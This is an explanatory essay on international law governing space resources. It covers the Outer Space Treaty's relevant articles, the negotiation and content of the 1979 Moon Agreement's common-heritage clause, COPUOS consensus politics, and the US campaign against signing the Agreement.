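# Multilateral regimes for sharing space resources: the Moon Agreement, the Hague building blocks and the United Nations working group

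## What international law already says about taking resources from space

Space resources are non-living materials that people could extract beyond the Earth, such as water ice on the Moon or metal in an asteroid. Lawyers disagree about whether sunlight at a favourable site also counts. Nobody mines these materials commercially yet. The foundation of the law that would apply is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major spacefaring states have joined but which does not mention mining.

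Diplomats and lawyers have made three attempts to fill this gap with shared rules on space resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and left the detailed rules for later. In 2019, a working group of officials, companies and scholars in The Hague published "building blocks" for a future framework. A United Nations working group is now drafting principles that it hopes to agree on by 2027.

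### The resources at stake

Most plans put water ice first. A crew can drink the water or breathe the oxygen in it, and a plant can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket propellant. Propellant made on the Moon does not have to be launched from Earth. The ice lies near the lunar poles, where the Sun stays low because the Moon's axis is nearly upright. The floors of some deep polar craters get no direct sunlight and stay cold enough to keep ice for a very long time. In 2009 NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one of them, Cabeus, and detected water in the plume. Nobody knows well how much ice the other craters hold or how hard it would be to dig out.

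The low Sun also keeps a few ridges and crater rims near the poles lit for most of the year, while the rest of the Moon goes through two weeks of darkness every month. A solar plant on one of these ridges could run almost continuously, and some of the ridges are near the dark craters where the ice is.

Mining metals is a more distant prospect. Lunar soil contains iron, aluminium and titanium in minerals, and some asteroids consist largely of iron and nickel, with traces of platinum and related metals.

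First come, first served does little harm to latecomers on asteroids, which are so numerous that a company that finds one taken can go to another. It does much more harm at the Moon's poles, where good sites are few and small. The Sun is on the horizon there, so a tall array of solar panels throws a long shadow over anything behind it, and a spacecraft that lands close to an existing plant will blast it with dust. The first operator to arrive could use these hazards to keep others away without claiming any ground. The law scholar Rossana Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, warns that first come, first served could also widen the economic gap between countries with the money and technology for space and countries without them.

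### The Outer Space Treaty

The treaty, whose full title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, opened for signature in January 1967, when only governments flew in space. COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties as of 1 January 2025, and Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year. Five of the treaty's seventeen articles bear most directly on mining.

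Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space without discrimination, with free access to every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies. But they must do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", rich or poor. The treaty does not define "benefit" or "interests", and, as Deplano points out, it has no mechanism for sharing anything. On the narrowest reading she finds among scholars, a state's activities in space need only avoid harming other states. Other scholars hold that the activities must benefit all states at once, however much or little. On the most demanding reading, it matters whether poorer states can really use what they receive, and so whether the shares are fair.

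Some scholars call the clause only a moral duty because states have largely ignored it in practice. *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Töpfer 2026), argues that the clause is binding but requires less than its wording might suggest. States have put it into practice through training, access to data, technical help and cooperation, but have never accepted that it requires them to hand over technology or a set share of their profits. Töpfer's view seems the better one, because "shall be carried out" expresses an obligation but the article doesn't specify who owes what to whom. A government would probably not be in breach if one of its companies sold lunar water and kept all the proceeds.

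Article II of the Outer Space Treaty sets out the principle of non-appropriation, which bars states from making any part of outer space their own by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Running a mine in a crater for fifty years, for example, would not make the crater a state's territory. It is disputed whether the ban also covers ice or metal that has already been extracted. Some states have passed mining laws based on the view that it does not.

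Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of private firms, and "the appropriate State Party" must authorise those firms and keep supervising them. The treaty does not define which state is the appropriate one, so states can disagree when a firm has its headquarters in one country and launches from another. The treaty also does not bind the firm itself, so national law has to do that, usually through a licence. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* (2019), Brian Israel, who had worked as a lawyer at the US State Department and for the asteroid-mining firm Planetary Resources, calls national legislation the crucial interface between private operators and the treaty. An international rule on mining will therefore reach a company only if a state with authority over that company accepts the rule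 and enforces it at home.

Article IX obliges states to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties and to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals could cause harmful interference with the activities of others, it must hold consultations before going ahead. A state that fears interference from another's planned activity may request consultations. The duty to consult is limited because the state planning the activity makes the first judgement of whether there is a risk. The treaty also attaches no consequence to talks that fail and gives the other state no power to stop the project.

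Consultation also depends on states knowing what others are planning. Under Article XI, they agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their activities, though only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". In almost six decades, they have made slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to the article, according to *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026), a paper from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL). The article sets no format or deadline for reports and no penalty for failing to submit them. Governments tend to publish press releases and web pages instead, and they rarely report military missions. IISL thinks location information would be especially useful on the Moon, where it could help operators see early on that they need to coordinate.

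Suppose companies from two countries want ice from the same crater. Both may go there, but neither country can own it. Each government must license and supervise its own company, publicly share what information it feasibly can about the mission, and consult the other government if it expects harmful interference. These rules do not settle which company digs first, how much it may take, how far away the other must stay, or whether either owes anything to countries without a space programme. The words "mining" and "resource" do not appear in the treaty. *Equity in the Space Frontier*, an article published by the Canadian Bar Association, notes that none of the space treaties sets out an explicit framework for extraction.

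Brian Israel regards this openness as part of the treaty's design. He compares the treaty to the US Constitution: its general principles rule out some solutions, and states negotiate the rest as new activities arise. That description is fair, but it makes the system depend entirely on negotiation. The treaty created no court to settle disputes over sites and no authority to allocate them. The law of the sea, by contrast, has an institution to manage deep-seabed minerals, as Deplano notes.

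### Treaties, custom and non-binding principles

A new rule on mining could take one of several legal forms, and the form decides whom it binds.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A party to the Outer Space Treaty can leave on one year's notice, and an amendment takes effect only for the parties that accept it. A majority of parties, however large, could therefore not use the amendment procedure to impose a mining rule on a spacefaring state that refused it.

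A rule of customary international law exists when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The rule binds even states that never signed a treaty, except those that objected persistently while it was forming. Töpfer reports that lawyers widely regard the Outer Space Treaty as customary law, in which case its basic principles would still bind a state that withdrew. Custom offers much less on mining, because there is so little state conduct to go on. Deplano concludes that custom also contributes little on benefit-sharing, which means passing gains on to states that did not earn them, because too few states have had space technology and space laws of their own.

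Non-binding principles are agreed statements of what states should do, often adopted as resolutions of the UN General Assembly. A state that ignores them breaks no law, but they can still have effects. In 1963, for example, the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for outer space. It was not binding, yet lawyers widely took it to state existing custom, and *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) describes the treaty that followed four years later as substantially similar.

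The other example is satellite photography of the Earth, which set off a dispute between states. Brian Israel likens it to the present dispute over space resources, with a similar geographic split and similar arguments about who gains. The General Assembly unanimously adopted principles on remote sensing in 1986, but only after a decade of negotiation. The principles became enforceable law for American companies because the United States was willing to apply them through a 1992 statute and the regulations under it.

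States now strongly prefer this softer form. Hasan Abbas, a Pakistani delegate whom the Open Lunar Foundation interviewed for *Inside COPUOS*, divides the history into roughly two decades of treaties, two of resolutions, and a period of guidelines since the early 2000s. He sees no current discussion of a binding treaty, but does not rule one out in the future. In April 2026, the United States delegation said that the existing legal framework was effective and that states did not need further binding agreements on the fundamental issues, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

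### COPUOS and the rule of consensus

Nearly all of this happens in the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which the General Assembly set up in the late 1950s. It has a scientific and technical subcommittee and a legal one. A proposal usually starts in a subcommittee, then goes to the full committee and on to the General Assembly. COPUOS had 110 member states in 2026, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Peter Martinez, 2026).

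COPUOS decides by consensus, adopting a text without a vote and only if no member formally objects. Every member therefore has a veto, including those that never accepted the Outer Space Treaty. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a non-profit organisation that follows the committee's work, counted eighteen such members, along with thirty parties to the treaty that had no seat on the committee.

Abbas defends the consensus rule, arguing that it is slow but produces lasting outcomes, which matters where compliance is hard to check. Martinez also wants to keep the rule, but concedes that a larger and more varied membership has to weaken texts further to reach agreement. The June 2026 session illustrates the difficulty. Earlier in the year the United States had rejected the phrase "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations". China and several others insisted on the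 old wording, and none of the proposed compromises won agreement. The committee also failed to adopt its report. That left it and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027, when the working group on space resources hopes to finish, and Italy, as chair, had to keep looking for one.

Some states also find it harder than others to use the veto they hold on paper. Van Eijk shows from diplomatic archives that in the 1960s the chair would declare a decision taken "unless I hear any objection", so a delegation had to be in the room to object. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the main points privately and often called meetings at short notice. Chad, a member with very few diplomats, missed all the 1966 sessions on the Outer Space Treaty. Poorer states that did attend could hardly risk losing trade or aid by holding up the two powers. These states are better organised today.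 The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, coordinates its positions in Vienna, where COPUOS meets, and is much harder to ignore than a single state.

However, a government that lets the committee adopt a treaty text by consensus is not bound by the treaty unless it chooses to join. COPUOS adopted the Moon Agreement by consensus in 1979, and the agreement had 17 parties at the start of 2025.

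## The Moon Agreement and its common-heritage clause

COPUOS spent most of the 1970s working on the Moon Agreement, and its longest dispute was over the common heritage of mankind. This principle holds that an area and its resources belong to no state, and that states should manage them under shared rules and share the benefits. The committee had to decide whether the principle should cover the Moon and, if so, what it would require of a country able to mine there.

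### Argentina's draft and the Soviet reply

The common-heritage idea came up twice at the United Nations in 1967. Aldo Armando Cocca, the Argentine delegate to the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS, said that mankind had become a subject of international law in its own right, with outer space as its common property. In November, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the General Assembly declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Studies had pointed to valuable metals on the ocean floor, and many governments did not want only the most advanced countries to gain from them. In *The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"*, Helmut Tuerk (2009) doubts that the principle would have entered space law without the seabed debate. Tuerk was an Austrian delegate in the Moon negotiations and later a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

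Argentina's draft, submitted in June 1970, declared the natural resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies the common heritage of all mankind. Irmgard Marboe (2019) notes in *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* that the draft also set separate rules for material used where it was found and material brought to Earth. All peoples were to benefit, and the division of the gains had to reflect both the needs of developing countries and the rights of those who did the work. The final treaty keeps both considerations. Egypt, India and the United States supported the draft.

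The Soviet Union answered in June 1971 with a draft that covered only the Moon. It left out the common heritage and had no provisions on commercial exploitation, but it did contain two provisions that appear in the final treaty. One barred states and everyone else from owning the Moon's surface or subsoil, and the other called for due regard to the interests of present and future generations.

### The deadlock

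In 1972 the Legal Subcommittee approved a preamble and 21 articles for the treaty, and a year later its working group drafted six more provisions. Progress then stalled. In April 1979, COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its Eighteenth Session* (1979) listed three issues as still unresolved: which bodies the treaty should cover, what states should report about their missions, and what should happen to the Moon's natural resources. Delegates generally saw agreement on resources as the key to settling the other two.

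Developing countries saw no valid reason to treat lunar minerals differently from seabed minerals. They wanted an international authority to act for mankind on the Moon, like the one negotiators were then designing for the seabed. In 1973 India argued that nobody should exploit the Moon's resources except under a future international regime, which amounted to a moratorium. The Soviet Union refused to borrow concepts from other branches of law. It would go no further than the Outer Space Treaty, which calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind".

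The United States took a position between these two. It accepted that states should one day negotiate how to share the benefits, but it rejected any moratorium in the meantime. Tuerk describes its 1972 proposal, under which all parties would promptly meet to negotiate once a third of them believed that practical use of the resources had begun or would probably begin within two years. Until then, use of the resources "should continue to be unimpeded".

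Proposals kept coming. UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, lists drafts from 1974 alone by the United States, Bulgaria, India and Mongolia, as well as a joint draft by India and Nigeria. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a 1978 study, counted almost thirty drafts on natural resources since 1972 and about fifteen on the treaty's scope.

### The compromise

In the spring of 1978 Tuerk put forward a complete text that drew on all the earlier drafts. In June Peter Jankowitsch, the Austrian who chaired COPUOS, told the committee that the gap between governments had narrowed considerably, according to COPUOS's *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1978). The committee thought the Austrian text could lead to a consensus, but time ran out, and delegations still had to consult their governments.

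That text did not yet contain the words that would settle the matter. The Space Studies Institute pointed out that the text's opening paragraph on resources was practically identical to the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on the seabed. A state that accepted the text might therefore have seemed to accept whatever the seabed negotiators decided "common heritage" meant.

The Legal Subcommittee's working group went through the text article by article in March and April 1979. At the request of some delegations, it put all of Article XI, on resources, in square brackets to show that the wording was not agreed. Some delegations still wanted a treaty about the Moon alone, with nothing on resources. Others then proposed a new first paragraph, which Marboe attributes to Brazil. It kept the declaration of common heritage but added that the principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this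 Agreement", particularly in the paragraph on a future regime. Its sponsors promised to ask their governments to approve the rest of the Austrian text without further substantial changes if the others tentatively accepted the paragraph, but the working group still could not agree.

The full committee reached agreement later that year and extended the treaty to the other bodies of the solar system. All 47 members of COPUOS approved the result. Tuerk believes that the text won general acceptance because it limited the common-heritage principle to the Agreement itself and tied the principle to a regime that states would set up only when they needed one. He presents this link as part of the Austrian compromise, but the 1979 report shows that the crucial words replaced Austria's own first paragraph a year after Austria submitted it.

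The United States and the Soviet Union both sponsored the draft resolution on the UN General Assembly's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December 1979, and the Agreement entered into force on 11 July 1984, thirty days after the fifth ratification. Tuerk explains that the drafters required only five ratifications because they saw the Agreement as a regime valid for all states, including those that never joined. He concedes that the small number of parties has since cast doubt on this view. The view was always hard to reconcile with the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

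### The places it covers

The final text of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) mostly mentions only "the moon". Article 1 extends these references to every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth, so the rules for the Moon also apply to asteroids. If states later adopt specific rules for a particular body, those rules take precedence.

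References to the Moon also include orbits around it and trajectories to or around it. Read literally, this covers orbits around the other bodies too, and perhaps even orbits around the Sun. The article excludes extraterrestrial material that reaches the Earth's surface naturally, so a person who finds a meteorite has no duties under the Agreement.

### Article 11, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 declares that "the moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind", then adds the limiting words from 1979. Because of those words, a party cannot be required to pay a royalty or accept a mining authority merely because seabed law attaches these obligations to the same phrase. Any such obligations must come from the Agreement or from the regime that its parties create.

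This leaves the principle with rather little content of its own. Paragraph 1 relies on the future regime to give the principle meaning, while Article 18 requires the parties to base that regime on the principle. The Agreement itself establishes that nobody may own the Moon or the resources still in it, that the parties must make rules for exploitation together, and that those rules must serve certain purposes. The common heritage concerns the Moon and its resources themselves, while Article 4 keeps the older phrase, "the province of all mankind", for the Moon's exploration and use.

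Paragraph 2 repeats the principle of non-appropriation from the Outer Space Treaty almost word for word.

Paragraph 3 goes further by barring states, international organisations, companies and individuals from owning the Moon's surface, its subsurface or "natural resources in place". Putting a station or a mine on the Moon creates no ownership of the ground beneath it. Some people have argued that the Outer Space Treaty leaves private claims open because it bars "national" appropriation. The Moon Agreement rules out such claims for its parties.

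Two phrases in the paragraph matter to a mining company. "In place" suggests that the ban covers ice in the ground but not water extracted from it, although the Agreement does not expressly grant ownership of extracted resources. The bans are also "without prejudice" to the future regime, so the parties could agree on rights at a site that no state or company could claim alone, such as an exclusive ten-year licence to dig there.

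Paragraph 4 restates the Outer Space Treaty's freedom of exploration and use, but makes it subject to the terms of the Agreement.

In paragraph 5, which contains the central promise, the parties "undertake to establish an international regime", including appropriate procedures, to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The Agreement does not prescribe an authority, a licensing system or a fee, so a short set of rules that national governments apply might be enough to fulfil the promise.

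In preparation for that day, paragraph 6 extends the Outer Space Treaty's qualified duty to share information so that it covers any natural resources that parties discover. A company that has paid to survey a crater may dislike this, since its rivals would learn where the ice is.

Paragraph 7 lists four main purposes for the regime:

- the orderly and safe development of the Moon's natural resources
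- their rational management
- the expansion of opportunities to use them
- an equitable sharing of the benefits by all parties, with special consideration for the interests and needs of developing countries and for the efforts of countries that contributed directly or indirectly to exploring the Moon.

The last purpose concerns governments most, and it is narrower than the phrase "common heritage of mankind" suggests. Only parties have a claim to share, so a poor country outside the Agreement gets nothing under this paragraph. Tuerk calls the definition balanced because it recognises that sharing cannot be equitable if it ignores those who did the work. But "equitable" does not mean equal, and the paragraph supplies no formula. A regime could claim to satisfy it by giving developing countries free data and training, or by giving them half of a mine's profit.

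Paragraph 8 requires all activities involving natural resources to be compatible with these four purposes and with the rules on samples in Article 6. Unlike most of Article 11's mechanisms, this duty does not depend on the regime, so it already applies.

### Samples, reports and visits

Article 6 allows parties to collect samples of minerals and other substances for science and take them home. The samples remain at the disposal of the party that collected them, although it should consider sharing a portion with other parties and with scientists. During scientific investigations, parties may also use lunar material in quantities appropriate to support their missions. A research station could therefore melt ice for drinking water or split it to make fuel for the trip home. A plant that sells fuel to passing spacecraft would need authorization under another part of the Agreement.

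The Agreement also improves on the weak reporting duties of the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article 5, parties should report the time, purpose, location and duration of each mission as soon as possible after launch. During missions longer than sixty days, they should report every thirty days, though after six months they need report only significant additions. A party that learns another plans to work in the same area at the same time must promptly share its own timing and plans. If two companies from party states were heading for the same crater, their governments would therefore have to exchange more information, and exchange it earlier, than they do today. Article 9 limits each station to the area it needs and forbids it from impeding other parties' access to the rest of the Moon.

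Article 15 lets any party check on the others. Parties may visit all vehicles, equipment and stations on the Moon if they give reasonable advance notice, so that the two sides can consult and avoid accidents. A party that suspects a breach may request consultations, which the other must begin without delay and any third party may join. If the talks fail, the parties in dispute must use other peaceful means of their choice. Any party may also ask the Secretary-General for help without the other side's consent. This is stronger than the consultation duty in the Outer Space Treaty, because a reluctant state cannot keep the matter private. But the Agreement has no court, and neither the Secretary-General nor anyone else can impose a decision, such as ordering a company to stop digging.

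### Does mining have to wait?

The Agreement does not make clear whether a company from a party state may sell lunar water before any regime exists.

The case for waiting rests first on paragraph 5, which requires parties to set up the regime as exploitation is *about to* become feasible. This timing suggests that they meant the rules to come first. Article 6 supports the same reading, because the drafters would hardly have needed to permit taking samples and supplying scientific missions if everyone were already free to take whatever they liked. Paragraph 8 also makes every resource activity subject to the purpose of sharing benefits, which a company cannot easily satisfy while no regime exists to decide what share is equitable. On this reading, the company may prospect and test its machines, but it must not begin commercial mining.

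The argument that parties need not wait for the regime before exploiting resources starts from the lack of an express ban. India had asked for one, but the final text does not include it. The United States had opposed a moratorium throughout the negotiations, and Tuerk reports that developing countries stopped insisting on one after the compromise. The drafters also had a model for one, since the General Assembly had already declared a moratorium on deep-seabed resources. Article 8 lets parties carry out their activities anywhere on or below the Moon's surface, subject to the Agreement. If nobody could exploit resources before the regime existed, paragraph 8 would have little left to govern beyond exploration and the uses that Article 6 already covers.

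The view that mining need not wait seems the better one. States do not usually give up a freedom by implication, especially when some of them have refused for seven years to give it up. Tuerk had an interest in presenting his compromise as acceptable to everybody, but the text supports him on this point.

That freedom has limits. The company's government would have to ensure that the mining was safe and orderly and did not interfere with other parties, and it would need some credible way to share the benefits. It would also remain bound by its promise in paragraph 5, which it would break if it let its companies mine for years while it obstructed talks on a regime, even if extracting each load of ice was lawful at the time. For an investor, the worst feature is that nobody can say in advance what would count as compliance.

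### When the duty begins, and who can call a conference

The duty to create a regime depends on the word "feasible", which the Agreement does not define. Extracting a litre of water on the Moon would show that exploitation is technically feasible, but not that anyone could do it at a profit. The Agreement also names nobody to decide when the duty takes effect. The American proposal of 1972 had addressed this problem by allowing a third of the parties to trigger a meeting by declaring their opinion that the time had come.

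Opinions on the prospect of commercial exploitation have shifted quickly. In 2009 Tuerk saw it "nowhere in sight". *Relaunching the Moon Agreement*, a 2016 article in *Air and Space Law*, already described it as about to become feasible. In COPUOS's *Proposal for the establishment of a working group* (2019), Belgium, a party, and Greece, a non-party, told the Legal Subcommittee that current developments "may be interpreted" as activating the duty. The cautious wording is understandable, because if the duty has begun, each party should already be working on a regime.

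Article 18 provides two ways to take the matter up. One required the General Assembly to put the question of reviewing the Agreement on its provisional agenda in 1994, ten years after the Agreement entered into force. The Assembly considered whether the text needed revision and left it unchanged. The European Space Agency's reference page, *Moon Agreement*, lists the outcome as resolution 49/34, whose title shows that the Assembly dealt with the review as part of its general business on space cooperation. The review produced no regime and no conference of the parties.

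The treaty text requires only the agenda item, not a review conference, although Tuerk says one should have taken place after ten years. At any time since July 1989, one third of the parties could have asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference, if a majority of the parties agreed. With 17 parties, six would have to make the request and nine would have to support it, and no spacefaring power outside the Agreement could block them.

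A review conference under Article 18 would have to consider how to implement Article 11, paragraph 5, in light of new technology. But Article 18 sets no voting rule and gives the conference no power to impose a regime on a party that disagrees. As in the Outer Space Treaty, amendments bind only the parties that accept them (Article 17), and a party can withdraw on one year's notice (Article 20). A government that disliked the emerging regime could therefore withdraw before it had to share anything.

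### The case for the Agreement

Developing countries' case for the common-heritage clause began with fairness. They argued that no state made the Moon or has a better title to it than any other, so the few countries that got there first should not set the terms for everyone else. They had won recognition of this principle for the seabed and asked why it should not apply in space too. Their argument is also practical, because a country without a space programme has the most influence before mining begins, while future miners still want an agreed framework. Once companies have occupied the best sites, it has much less to bargain with.

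In 2008 seven parties to the Moon Agreement made a more legal and commercial case for other governments to join. Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and the Philippines set out their reasons in COPUOS's *Joint statement on the benefits of adherence to the Agreement* (2008). They pointed out that Article 11 is the only article in the UN space treaties that foresees the exploitation of natural resources. They saw it as a legal route to mining, whereas the Outer Space Treaty offers only general principles. They also stressed that the Agreement does not rule out private companies or commercial sales, as long as these are compatible with the common heritage.

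The seven states regarded the lack of detail as a strength. Negotiators in 1979 could not know what lunar mining would look like, so they left the states involved to design the rules once it became feasible, based on the technology and politics of the time. The states called this "an intelligent approach" in their statement. They also saw benefits for today's missions, because the Agreement treats everyone on the Moon as an astronaut entitled to help, protects equipment that ends up in the wrong place, and makes it easier to reject claims to own lunar land.

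These are good arguments, especially the one about timing, since a detailed mining code from 1979 would by now be badly out of date. But deferring the hard questions also means that a government cannot know what it is signing up to. The statement offers little reassurance, because its sponsors expressly declined to present it as a joint position or an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. An investor could not rely on it as proof that commercial mining was allowed.

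Belgium and Greece also argued in 2019 that national approaches would lead to conflicts between competing operators if states had no international guidance. They considered the four purposes in Article 11 a sound basis for a common framework, whether or not a state had ratified the Agreement. Their paper changed the last purpose from sharing among "all States Parties" to sharing among "all States". They also warned against ending up with two regimes, one for parties to the Moon Agreement and one for everyone else.

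### An implementation agreement

Some supporters think a second treaty could save the Moon Agreement. Their model is the 1994 agreement that changed the seabed-mining rules in the Convention on the Law of the Sea after industrialised countries objected to them. Dennis O'Brien (2018), who works with the Space Treaty Project, proposes the same approach for the Moon in *UNISPACE +50*. O'Brien goes through private companies' objections one by one and suggests clauses to address most of them.

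On property, the most important issue, O'Brien reads "in place" to mean that resources belong to whoever removes them, but thinks the operator would need permission from an agency under the new regime. That agency could grant priority rights, an idea he takes from the Hague working group's draft. These are exclusive rights to search for or recover resources at a registered site for a limited time. The agreement would also rule out a publicly owned mining company like the one the seabed treaty created. Companies would pay for licences, as seabed contractors do, and would share technology only at a fair commercial price, except for technology that governments restrict for security reasons. O'Brien would also model decision-making on the seabed system, with an assembly of all members and a smaller council that reserves seats for particular interests, including the largest economies.

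The Space Treaty Project later condensed this into a ten-paragraph model agreement. It offers companies recognised property rights in return for public duties, and lets members decide disputed questions later, such as payments to other states.

The proposal shows that the Moon Agreement is compatible with commercial mining, since nothing in Article 11 prevents the parties from adopting most of these clauses. It is less convincing on benefit-sharing. O'Brien suggests that companies could largely fulfil this duty by meeting their other obligations, such as protecting the environment and publishing information, and treating the expense as a cost of doing business. A developing country could fairly reply that a company's spending on its own compliance does not give the country the share of the benefits it was promised. If the parties leave payments for later, they will again postpone the question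 that the 1979 negotiators left to them.

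## Why the spacefaring states rejected the Moon Agreement

The United States helped to write the Moon Agreement and co-sponsored the resolution that adopted it, but never signed it. The Senate never voted on the Agreement, although many accounts say that it defeated the treaty. A president would have had to sign the Agreement and submit it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. On 29 and 31 July 1980, the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space held hearings that people sometimes mistake for a rejection, but it was part of the Commerce Committee, which had no jurisdiction over treaties. The subcommittee's transcript, *The Moon Treaty* (1980), records testimony from both the officials who had negotiated the Agreement and the people who wanted to stop it.

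### The campaign against signing

The L5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts with about 3,500 members in 1979 and 4,000 a year later, was the first to oppose the agreement. Its members hoped to use lunar material to build a colony at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where a spacecraft can hold a fairly stable position. A treaty that made lunar material hard to obtain threatened that plan. Members gave tens of thousands of dollars to the campaign against the agreement, and the society hired a Washington lawyer, Leigh Ratiner.

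Until January 1977, Ratiner was the chief American negotiator on seabed mining at the conference drafting the Law of the Sea Convention. According to Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980), he had also represented Kennecott Copper, a mining company, during those talks. Ratiner told the Senate subcommittee that he no longer had any clients in ocean mining and that the society had taken no corporate money for this campaign.

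Ratiner opened the campaign against the treaty in the House of Representatives on 6 September 1979, two months after COPUOS had agreed on the text. Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, called the treaty "a giveaway of unprecedented proportions" and asked Congress to persuade President Carter to oppose opening it for signature. On 30 October Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made the same request to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. The American delegation went ahead anyway, but the administration now knew that the two senators most important to the treaty's chances opposed it as drafted.

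By March 1980, no member of Congress had come out in favour of the agreement, according to *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980). Carolyn Henson, a founder of the L5 Society, was not a neutral source, but the officials who testified that summer named no supporters in Congress either. Opponents inside the State Department had meanwhile started an interagency review that was due to reach a decision by the end of May.

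Some large companies joined the opposition, including United Technologies, which ran a newspaper advertisement warning that the treaty would mean "socializing the moon". Charles Sheffield, president of the American Astronautical Society, expected American and Western European industry to lose most, since the treaty would hardly affect countries where the state ran all space activity. In *AAS Against Lunar Agreement*, Sheffield (1980) wrote that signing might be the worst mistake in American diplomatic history. He had softened his position by July, when he told the subcommittee that outright rejection was the wrong approach and that the government should get the disputed terms defined before ratifying the treaty.

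The advertisements made industry look more united than it was. The government had asked more than 25 companies for their views. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate subcommittee that about half of those that replied thought the treaty would keep private enterprise out of space mining. The other half, he said, would accept it if the United States attached declarations explaining how it understood the terms.

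### The risk to investors

Ratiner's most practical argument was that the Agreement would stop private mining in practice, whatever its legal effect, because companies would have to invest heavily before governments had settled the rules. A mining company first studies samples, then prospects, then explores a deposit and tests equipment. This may take 15 or 20 years and hundreds of millions of dollars before the company has anything to sell. Under the Agreement, governments would begin to negotiate the regime when exploitation was "about to become feasible", near the end of that period, and the talks might last another ten years. Ratiner argued that no sensible board would take that risk and that shareholders might sue one that did.

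Art Dula, a Houston lawyer, also saw a legal problem. His *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty* relied on a statement by Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, who had led the American delegation in 1979. Hosenball had welcomed the absence of a moratorium because it allowed "experimental beginnings" and then "pilot operations". Dula concluded that full-scale mining would have to wait, and doubted that a company could pass off a profitable mine as an experiment. The two phrases do not support that conclusion, because Hosenball had said in the same statement that the treaty placed no moratorium on exploitation.

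In the official reply, Owen said that the United States had rejected a moratorium throughout the negotiations, that proposals for one had failed, and that American companies would keep their right to mine both before and after any regime was established. He conceded that investors faced uncertainty, but said they would face it without the treaty too, because some governments believed that the Outer Space Treaty already barred private ownership of extracted material. He argued that the Moon Agreement at least implied that a company could own what it had removed, and that it forbade other parties to interfere with the company's work. If investors still hesitated, Congress could pass a law to reassure them, as it had just done for seabed miners.

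Other officials were less convinced that a duty to share benefits would deter investment. Hosenball noted that oil companies had invested heavily in the North Sea even though the British government took half the equity. When Senator Harrison Schmitt asked NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, whether such a duty would have a chilling effect on investment, Frosch answered, "Only if you insist upon being chilled." Investors already faced the possibility that Congress would raise taxes.

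Schmitt's best questions were about the boundaries of a mine. He was a geologist who had walked on the Moon in 1972, and he knew that a mining company needs a deposit large enough to repay its investors over decades. Article 9 allows a station only the area it requires, so Schmitt asked what would stop a rival from landing next door and taking the rest of the ore. Hosenball compared the rules to those for American public land, where a miner registers a location and keeps it by working it. He believed that an operator on the Moon would have a "de facto claim". Schmitt replied, "It better be darn clear there is." Hosenball also admitted that nobody in the negotiating group had mining experience and that he could recall no outside advisers.

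Ratiner called the comparison absurd. Under the American mining law of 1872, whoever finds a deposit gains the exclusive right to it in return for about $100 worth of work a year. He argued that under any regime developing countries were likely to accept, the finder would have to ask an international organisation for permission and might not get it.

Schmitt was right that the Agreement gives a miner no exclusive area, but staying out of it does not solve the problem, because the Outer Space Treaty doesn't provide one either. An investor who needs secure boundaries needs more international rules, although perhaps different ones. Critics of the Agreement hoped that rejecting it would lead to mines, but more than four decades later American companies still do not mine the Moon commercially. This suggests that the cost of getting there was a bigger obstacle than Article 11.

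### What "common heritage" meant in practice

The United States had itself used the phrase "common heritage of all mankind" in its 1972 proposal on lunar resources. Owen explained that American negotiators thought the phrase had no fixed legal meaning and added to the Outer Space Treaty only a duty to negotiate in good faith about a regime.

The seabed talks gave the phrase "common heritage of mankind" a meaning that many American companies disliked. Ratiner compared the aims listed in Article 11 of the Moon Agreement with what negotiators had made of similar words in the draft Law of the Sea Convention. They had used "rational management" to justify production limits that would protect developing countries mining the same metals on land. "Equitable sharing" had led to international taxes and a duty to hand over technology. Negotiators had used "expansion of opportunities" to argue for quotas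 that would keep any one country from taking too many sites.

Ratiner did not claim that the Moon Agreement legally required any of this, but he argued that the same governments would come to the next conference with twelve years of practice in reading "common heritage" one way. He added that the word for "heritage" meant property in most of the UN's official languages. The subcommittee presented Owen with a statement by Christopher Pinto, a Sri Lankan expert on the law of the sea, who had said that if you touch the metal-bearing nodules on the ocean floor, "you touch my property". If developing countries took the same view of lunar ice, an American company would need their consent to mine it.

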